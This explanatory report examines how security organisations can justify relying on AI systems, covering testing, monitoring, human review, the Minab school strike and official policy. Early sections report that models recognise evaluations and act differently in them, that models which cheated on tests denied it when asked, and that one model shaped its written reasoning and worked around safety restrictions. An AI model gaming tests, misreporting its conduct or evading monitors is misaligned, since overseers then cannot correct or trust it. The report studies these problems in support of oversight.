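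A model may recognise that it is being tested without showing this in its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines six models whose inner workings are open to researchers. In every model, patterns of internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, so testers who read only the answers would usually not notice. The test questions came from standard benchmarks, which look unlike ordinary chat, so the patterns may partly reflect differences in style. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to near the level of American models within a few months.

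Researchers disagree about how much detecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output identifies the situation as a test. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

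Newer models may be more sensitive to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's models were tempted to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when told that the situation was part of a benchmark. The figures for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57 and 53 percent. Anthropic's own analysis linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects, the company gave little indication of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

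Security organisations can't correct for this by marking down every test score, since OpenAI's tests made its models look worse than they were and a benchmark label made Fable 5.2 look better. Running more trials doesn't help either. If a model recognises every trial as a test, even 30,000 trials show only how it behaves in tests. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model for this reason. The best available check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. The problem is much smaller for a system that only classifies images, although someone could plant a backdoor that activates only outside the test range.

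### Track records and surprise attacks

A long record in service can provide knowledge that tests alone do not. At the Army workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared AI with radar, which has had 80 years of gradual changes, performance tests and operator experience. Engineers who test a new radar know from this history which conditions are likely to cause trouble, but people who test AI products have little such history.

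Waiting will not solve the problem for strategic warning, which means alerting leaders to a major threat in time to act. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed officials, academics and companies in Britain and the United States and found that no AI system could consistently and accurately predict when international crises would break out.

Balakrishnan and colleagues give two main reasons why wars and coups are hard to predict. The first is a shortage of data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but wars and coups are rarer and have more varied causes. Most collections of conflict data contain only dozens of examples, or hundreds at best, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues would ideally like tens of thousands. The second reason is that crises often depend on individuals. A leader may act on impulse or hide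 a plan, and no agency would have been watching the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. AI models have improved greatly since the report appeared in April 2025, but better models do not increase the number of past invasions available for testing them.

The report mentions two apparent successes. Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. By the formula above, correctly predicting one invasion rules out only a miss rate above 95 percent. Even a system that predicted all 30 attacks in an archive could still have a miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Insurgents attack far more often than states invade one another, so a system like Raven Sentry can build a useful record, though only for that enemy and that war.

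A record of correct forecasts is also incomplete without the false alarms, which companies have less reason to publicise. Testing a language model on past crises is a poor substitute for a complete record, because its training data probably includes how they ended. Some correct forecasts do not show that a model is useful. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that most policymakers would not need a model to know that Denmark will be more stable than Niger. A fair test would therefore compare the model's forecasts with those that analysts make without it.

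Track records are more useful for narrower predictions. Some models forecast where troops will move over the next week or so, which gives testers dozens of results a year from a single region. Such evidence could justify using AI to monitor signs of growing danger, as the report recommends, but not treating its output as a finished warning of war.

### What explanations reveal

An explanation can make a system more useful without making it more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the classifier is usually right about one kind of case and wrong about another, people know when to use it. Explanations can also show that a system makes decisions for bad reasons, as when a text classifier bases them on the number of commas.

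An explanation may not give the real reason for an output. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software produced heatmaps showing which parts of a photograph of a dog influenced an image classifier. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked sensible, but the one for "transverse flute" was almost identical. An analyst who saw only the first would have been reassured, even though it gave no reason to prefer "husky" to "flute".

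Testers can check an explanation by changing the evidence it cites. If the explanation for identifying a missile launcher cites the launch rail, they can erase the rail from the image and run the system again. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Testers can also measure whether reading a system's explanations makes people better at predicting its outputs, because explanations can raise users' confidence without improving their predictions.

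Language models especially need this kind of check, because they write explanations the way they write any other text, and a plausible explanation may be false. Constantin reports that most of the models that cheated in the British tests would not admit it when asked. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what this reasoning contains. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

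Wood argues that explanations help designers and troubleshooters more than soldiers. Nobody reads them while a fully autonomous weapon is operating. An operator who supervises a weapon may have only seconds, which is too little time to read a full explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters. Wood also worries that commanders will treat an explainable system as safe for anyone to operate, and cut back on the training that teaches people when a particular system fails. On this view, an operator needs to know when a system will go wrong, but not necessarily why.

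The argument is strongest for weapons. It is weaker for an analyst who has a day to write an assessment, because the analyst can open the reports that a language model cites and see whether they support its claims. Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology also told the Army workshop about a study in which people with a better view of the information behind an automated system's suggestions performed better, trusted the system less and were better at noticing its mistakes. Showing users the information a system used may therefore be more useful than showing them why it reached its answer. For example, an officer who sees that a warning rests on a single week-old satellite image knows what to check.

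### Monitoring after deployment

Jacovi and colleagues consider cases from actual use the most representative evidence, though nobody controls which cases arise and the right answers are often unavailable. Monitoring can reveal behaviour too rare for most tests to find. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. A test with 3,000 trials would have about a 74 percent chance of missing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Anthropic's figure covers only what the monitors noticed, and even a rate that low could mean nearly 100 incidents in a million responses.

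In their 2019 article on cyber defence, Taddeo and colleagues proposed three safeguards. Suppliers should develop models in house and collect, check and store the training data themselves, since an attacker who broke into a cloud service might reach both the model and its data. They should use adversarial training, in which another AI system attacks the model so that it learns to resist, although this works only as well as the attacking system. They should also constantly compare the deployed system with a clone running in protected conditions. Taddeo and colleagues accepted that this comparison might cost too much for ordinary businesses, but wanted it done in full for national security.

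The clone suits a network-defence system that does one job and keeps learning while in use. If the deployed copy stops flagging traffic that the clone still flags, it has learned something it shouldn't have or someone has tampered with it. Taddeo and colleagues thought it might be practical to raise an alert at any difference between the two, for systems that met the other two requirements.

A threshold of zero would not work for today's language models, since two identical copies can answer the same question differently. An organisation would have to compare how often each copy gave a certain kind of answer. If the clone recommended escalation in 10 percent of its answers, for example, the organisation would need about 700 answers from each copy to reliably detect a rise to 15 percent in the deployed copy. The clone might also recognise the mock attacks as tests, which would make it a poor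 guide to behaviour in real use.

Most language models do not keep learning in use, so a deployed model and its clone should stay the same unless someone changes one. An organisation that holds the model's files can detect a change more easily by comparing digital fingerprints of the files than by comparing the two models' outputs. Neither method detects an attack through the inputs, because a forged report that misleads the deployed model will probably mislead the clone too. Customers who reach a model through its supplier's servers may not be able to use either method.

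The proposal's other elements, constant monitoring and an alert threshold set in advance, still suit general-purpose models. Instead of an exact clone, the organisation could keep an older version it has already tested. After every update, it could give the old and new versions the same set of its own cases. Any difference larger than the usual variation between answers would show what the update had changed.

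## Whether human review makes reliance justified

Organisations often answer doubts about an AI system by saying that a person checks its output before anyone acts on it. On this view, the system need not be trustworthy because the reviewer will catch its mistakes. When tests and monitoring leave the error rate uncertain, the case for relying on the system depends heavily on this claim. In September 2026, however, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

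Human review makes reliance justified for some tasks. Suppose a language model searches an archive for reports on a particular general, and nine in ten of the reports it finds are about someone else. An analyst can see whom each report is about in seconds and discard the irrelevant ones. The model is unreliable, but its false finds only waste a little time. It is much harder to check a claim that a building in a satellite photograph is a naval headquarters, because the photograph may not show enough to confirm or refute it.

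### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine the evidence as well as the recommendation. They may need only a few seconds to see that a cited report does not exist, but finding out who uses a building could take days.

The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system's own sources. If software marks a building as a barracks because a database lists it as one, an officer who checks the same database will confirm the label whether or not soldiers still live there, and so will a second officer.

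A competent reviewer can interpret the evidence and knows how the system tends to fail. For example, an imagery analyst who doesn't know that a classifier does badly in snow has no reason to check snowy scenes more carefully.

Authority to refuse has to exist in practice as well as on paper. An officer may have the right to reject a target but know that the commander wants a full list by morning and will question every rejection but no approvals. Lacking any one of authority, expertise, time or independent evidence can make the others useless. For example, an expert with plenty of time but no independent evidence can do little better than guess.

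Making a system more reliable can also weaken the human check on it. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day, the reviewer will encounter an error once every 20 working days on average. The reviewer therefore gets almost no practice at recognising errors, and the long runs of correct outputs encourage them to stop looking.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

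Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, undermines human review by letting errors through. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output despite evidence that it is better, and it leads reviewers to dismiss correct warnings.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a large experiment on both. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was justified. Polling companies recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

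Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, and learned after each round whether they were right. In the ten harder rounds that followed, they had either ten or seven seconds to decide, and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

After most of their answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. They were told that this adviser had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct were randomized in each round. In the control rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

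Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn used a statistical model to predict how the chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI varied with people's background in AI. They measured familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, experience by whether they had written code or used AI applications, and knowledge by two quiz questions.

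| Background in AI | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the expected shape, but few participants had scores near its far end. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 got full marks on both quiz questions.

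Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points, about half the effect of making the picture harder. People who generally distrusted AI paid less attention to the description than people who trusted AI. Participants followed an extensively tested human most often, but they preferred a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained analyst.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low switching rate among people with the least background as algorithm aversion and the peak as automation bias. But switching is not necessarily a sign of bias, because someone who drops a wrong answer after hearing correct advice has used the advice well. The rates also understate how often participants switched when the AI disagreed with them. Its advice was right about half of the time, so it contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of the rounds. If hardly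 anyone changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, people with the least background switched in about 40 percent of disagreements, those at the peak in about 50 percent and those with the most background in about 32 percent.

Whether a 50 percent switching rate is too high depends on how well people did without help. In the practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser every time, so by that standard the participants relied on it too little. But the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss, so following it could not have helped them much. The switching rates alone therefore do not show who was biased.

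An appendix to the paper covers only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Among participants with poor practice scores, about 50 percent of these switches were improvements for people with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for people with the most. This is the study's best evidence that knowing about AI helps people use it, although the share of improvements also depends on how many first answers were wrong.

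The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that nothing suggests they would do so differently. That is doubtful, because a trained air-defence operator should do much better than chance and will have seen the same system succeed and fail many times. The participants also risked neither punishment nor attack if they made a mistake. The results are a reasonable guide to how newcomers respond to an unfamiliar system.

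The advice in the aircraft experiment was also simple, a label of friend or enemy. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer more to language models because the models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. The experiment did not test whether fluent reasons persuade people more than a label alone.

### Telling good advice from bad

A better measure of a reviewer uses two rates: how often they accept correct advice after starting with a wrong answer, and how often they accept wrong advice after starting with a right one. Suppose reviewers disagree with a system on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 60.

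| Reviewer | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Total switches | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell good advice from bad | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Can usually tell | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Always follows the system | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100 | 60 |

The top two reviewers switch equally often, so they would score the same in an experiment that counted only switches. But one ends up with 80 right answers and the other with 50, which is fewer than the organisation would get with no reviewer, because overruling a fairly good system at random lowers accuracy.

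A weak reviewer may still be worth keeping in some cases. If the system's wrong recommendations would lead to strikes on civilians, stopping half of them may be worth losing half of the correct ones. But an organisation has to measure how well its reviewers perform before it can count them as a safeguard, and the fact that they rarely overrule the system is not evidence that the system is good.

### The Patriot shootdowns

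Soldiers had to review machines' judgements under pressure well before modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the Tornado's two crew and the F/A-18's pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for identifying friendly aircraft. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

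The Tornado was returning to base when the Patriot's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading for the battery. The crew queried the object electronically and got no friendly reply. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the ministry thought, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

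This crew had the authority to hold fire and more than eight times as long to decide as the operator in the earlier seven-second example, but they lacked independent evidence. The missing reply seemed to confirm what the display showed, although a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder would also have failed to reply. The crew also believed they were the target, so waiting seemed to risk their lives.

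The Patriot classified objects using rules that engineers had written, so its mistakes reveal little about how trained models fail. But the crew would have been in much the same position with a trained model. Their training had in effect taught them to trust the system more than was justified in the conditions they met.

### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

In the 2026 Iran war, the Maven Smart System and the language model Claude helped US Central Command produce targets much faster than reviewers had previously handled them. Kane and Chaudhry put the initial pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite the book *Project Maven* for a later rate of 5,000 targets in one day.

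Those figures set an upper limit on the time available for review if we assume a number of reviewers. The table is based on the assumption that a fixed number of teams worked continuously, each reviewing one target at a time, and that each target was reviewed once. The numbers of teams are hypothetical because the real staffing is not public.

| Pace | One target every | Time per target with 10 teams | With 50 teams |
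|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 5,000 in a day | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

If the teams rejected half of the candidates, they would have had to review twice as many, with half the time for each. But many targets in a planned war are fixed sites that staff can examine months in advance, so the pace of the first day does not prove that every review was hurried. At that pace, any review left until that day had to be short unless a great many people were working on it.

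*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, who calls the time operators have to review targets "exceedingly small" but gives no figure. He thinks commanders came to treat the number of targets struck as a measure of success, which would discourage anyone from rejecting a target. Officials cited by Axios said that in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. If the clearest military targets are struck first, later candidates are more likely to be doubtful, and reviewers should reject more of them.

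### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The exact toll is uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media gave higher figures.

Strong evidence indicates that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. Within two weeks, an American official said that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). A reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026) found that at least one US missile hit the school. The UN mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the nearby Revolutionary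 Guard compound, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected its report. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause.

Accounts of how the school became a target come mainly from unnamed officials, and the accounts agree most about errors in the data. The New York Times (2026) traced the coordinates to outdated material from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had historically given Iran's navy a low priority. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an error on the target list was probably the cause.

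*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a later investigation by Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls between the two, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. At least some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

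Bloomberg's sources said Maven then recommended the site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's investigation, Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

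Sources also told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

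AI's role is less clear. In March, investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest, whereas Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Neither description shows whether a model proposed the school, ranked it highly or just displayed a record that people had already approved. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That was his own assessment, and even if he is right, the person could have decided without checking anything.

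An official account could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not published one by 26 November. An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. In May, Cooper said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A US official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers. But Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

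### The AI, the data or the review

If the reported account is right, an accurate database entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike, since nobody has suggested that the United States meant to bomb a school. Acting on the alerts would probably have prevented it too, because anyone who looked at recent images with those alerts in mind could have seen a playground.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Maven, because the false entry would still have been there and people made this kind of mistake before they had AI. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. He called the strike a failure of fundamental targeting doctrine, which treats an image and an initial report as only the start of a check. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm,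 told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed staff, who had essentially no AI.

The clearest failures are therefore in the data and the review. AI may have contributed by making the list grow faster than people could check it, and by making an outdated record look like a new finding. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. That is a weak defence, because a system can work as designed and still recommend a target from a years-old record, and its designers could have made it withhold such a target.

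On this account, the review lacked independent information. An officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the targeting database would have found that they matched, because the recommendation relied on that database. Only the alerts gave commanders a reason to look beyond the database, and commanders had the authority to act on them. Once they knew that the intelligence behind the recommendation was years old and unverified, they were not justified in relying on it, because nobody could reverse the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a similar argument in legal terms, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

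This judgement depends on accounts that could change. Several of them come from the same few leaks, and people inside an investigation may have reasons to blame another office or the software. The claim that the data were out of date has the broadest support. The claims about overconfidence in Maven and the bypassed alerts each rest mainly on one news organisation's sources.

### Restoring the check

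Defenders of human review can reply that these were bad reviews, and that better training, interfaces and procedures would produce good ones. The Patriot and Minab cases do not refute this reply.

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right. But practice scores were so close to chance that some people with perfect scores had probably just been lucky. People who knew more about AI made better choices about when to switch, which is stronger evidence, but they weren't assigned to learn about AI, so other differences between people may explain the result. Kane and Chaudhry call for new spending on training to help operators avoid both over-trusting and under-trusting generative models.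 They add that when nobody has identified how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it in the field.

Training works best if it includes the system's mistakes. A Patriot crew that had practised on friendly aircraft with faulty transponders would have had a reason to doubt that a missing signal meant a threat. An organisation can use the same exercises to measure how well its reviewers perform. It can mix cases with known errors into their work, then record how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. If a team catches all of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate is probably below 10 percent for errors of that kind. The exercise has to reproduce the pace of real operations, because a team that catches every error when given an hour may catch few in three minutes.

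Interfaces can also help by showing reviewers the information behind a suggestion, as in the study Karen Feigh described to the US Army workshop. For a target, this could include the date of the newest image and the last time anyone confirmed the site's use. The reported alerts at Minab show the limit of this approach, since a commander in a hurry can dismiss a message on a screen. A stronger version would stop the process until a named person had checked recent evidence and recorded it.

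Such a rule requires time and staff. If a proper review takes one team an hour, a command reviewing 1,000 targets a day would need about 42 teams on duty at all times, or 125 teams working eight-hour shifts. A command with fewer teams has to strike fewer targets or accept weaker reviews. This trade-off is severe for a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in an hour, but much milder for a building that has stood in the same place for years, because staff can check it before the war and then look only for changes on the day of the strike.

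Using AI does not by itself bring these improvements. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of Project Maven's technology in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise could have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not build them. The technology that proposes targets could also search recent images for playgrounds or flag a new wall between two buildings, which would give reviewers evidence the old database lacks.

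Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because a military that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The last of the three stages of damage assessment is a DIA review of all the relevant intelligence, which almost always follows a noteworthy strike. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. According to the sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the findings to avoid the same mistake.

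## What the requirements for trustworthy AI demand

The official requirements for trustworthy AI cover human review, testing, documentation and fairness. A security organisation that meets them can tell a minister or a court that it followed the rules. Whether it also has good grounds to rely on a system depends on what the rules require and how compliance is checked.

### Four sets of requirements

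An expert group working for the European Commission published the earliest of the four main sets, a civilian one, in April 2019. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* contain seven requirements. The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. NATO agreed on six in October 2021, several worded much like the American ones, and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website. Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022 and, in November 2024, issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, on dependable AI, which directs staff on how to apply them.

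| Requirements | What they demand | Whom they bind | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Nobody, since adoption is voluntary | A checklist for self-assessment |
| US Defense Department | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | The department's staff, and suppliers through their contracts | Tests within defined uses, auditable documents, a way to switch the system off |
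| NATO | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | NATO and its members, as a political commitment | Testing and assurance, including NATO or national certification |
| JSP 936 | Human-centricity; responsibility; understanding; bias and harm mitigation; reliability | The Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through their contracts | Ethical risk assessments, named senior officers, assurance throughout a system's life |

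None of the four specifies a maximum error rate. Suppose two detectors are each tested on 300 missile launchers, and one misses 3 while the other misses 60. Both could satisfy the American principles if each has a defined use, good records, a responsible officer and an off switch. An organisation has to decide for itself that a miss rate of one in five is too high.

Under the American and NATO principles on reliability, AI systems should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them. This resembles the contract in Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust, and it suits a classifier that does one job. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model that staff use for whatever they like. To meet the principle in substance, an organisation would have to define each important task and test the model on it separately.

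The requirements are also vague about the human role. The Cove contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies how much time a reviewer needs or what share of errors they should catch. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether giving an operator seven seconds to abort a launch meets any of these standards.

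### Why the EU AI Act leaves defence out

The European Union's binding law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, does not apply to systems that public bodies or private companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, the main reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

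The exemption depends on the word "exclusively". If an army lends its image classifier to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same product to hospitals and armies must still comply with the Act in its civilian business. A European army might therefore buy a language model whose developer has met the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The army can learn something from that compliance about how the company documents and tests its models, but very little about how well the model ranks targets.

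### Justified confidence

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, asked how much confidence in a machine is enough in given circumstances. Its answer, in the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* of its 2021 final report, draws on the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". People need such grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

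A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a system produces $n$ recommendations a year, its reviewers catch a share $c$ of its errors, and the organisation can accept an average of $H$ uncaught errors a year. The system's error rate $e$ then has to satisfy

$$e \le \frac{H}{n(1-c)}$$

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and the organisation can accept one uncaught error a year, the system needs an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower when nobody reviews its output. Showing this takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, by the rule given earlier. If reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, the limit rises to 1 in 100 and about 300 trials are enough. If the pace of a war then cuts the reviewers' catch rate to 50 percent, the limit falls to 1 in 500, which takes about 1,500 trials to show. The system has not changed, but the organisation depends on it more, so the 300 trials that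 justified relying on it in peacetime are no longer enough.

The standard gives commanders the direction of this relationship but not the value of $H$, and NSCAI observed that agencies lacked common measures of whether AI systems would perform as intended. The commission considered the testing methods used for older systems inadequate for AI. It wanted continuous testing, instruments for monitoring systems as they run, and designs that limit the damage when a component fails. It also suggested labeling each system with the narrow task it was designed and tested for, and testing it again whenever someone uses it in a different setting. These proposals assume that confidence in a system can become outdated. NSCAI added that monitoring tools need protection too, since a spy could use them to gain access.

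### American policy in 2026

US policy has since put more weight on speed. The AI Acceleration Strategy, issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told the department's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to have new models ready for use within 30 days of public release. Meeting this target is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers".

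The strategy does not mention the five principles of 2020. Under "Responsible AI", it rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It also orders the digital office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. The principles are therefore at most guidance that officials must read alongside a policy of moving faster.

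The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. But assurance is one of the memorandum's four pillars, with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that their AI systems have four properties:

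- reliability, which means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions
- robustness, which means keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones
- steerability, which means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives
- controllability, which means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action

The definition of controllability resembles reliance in requiring some power to intervene, but it does not require intervention before any harm occurs. A crew that could switch off its air-defence system only after the first mistaken launch might still call the system controllable.

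Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance, directing no funding to it, and requiring agencies to deploy new models within a month. Only the complaint about funding matches the text. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum. The memorandum gave named officials, including the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency, until 3 October to produce a joint assurance strategy and standard methods of testing. A fairer objection is that several officials share the work, so it may be unclear who is responsible if it goes badly.

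Congress has set a slower timetable for assessing models. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the AI provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence law. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires that by June 2027 there be a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A model released in early 2026 that reached the department 30 days later could therefore be obsolete before anyone assessed it under the framework.

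The law counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer. A model that ten officers use to plan strikes might therefore escape an assessment that applies to a memo-writing tool with thousands of users.

### Directive 3000.09

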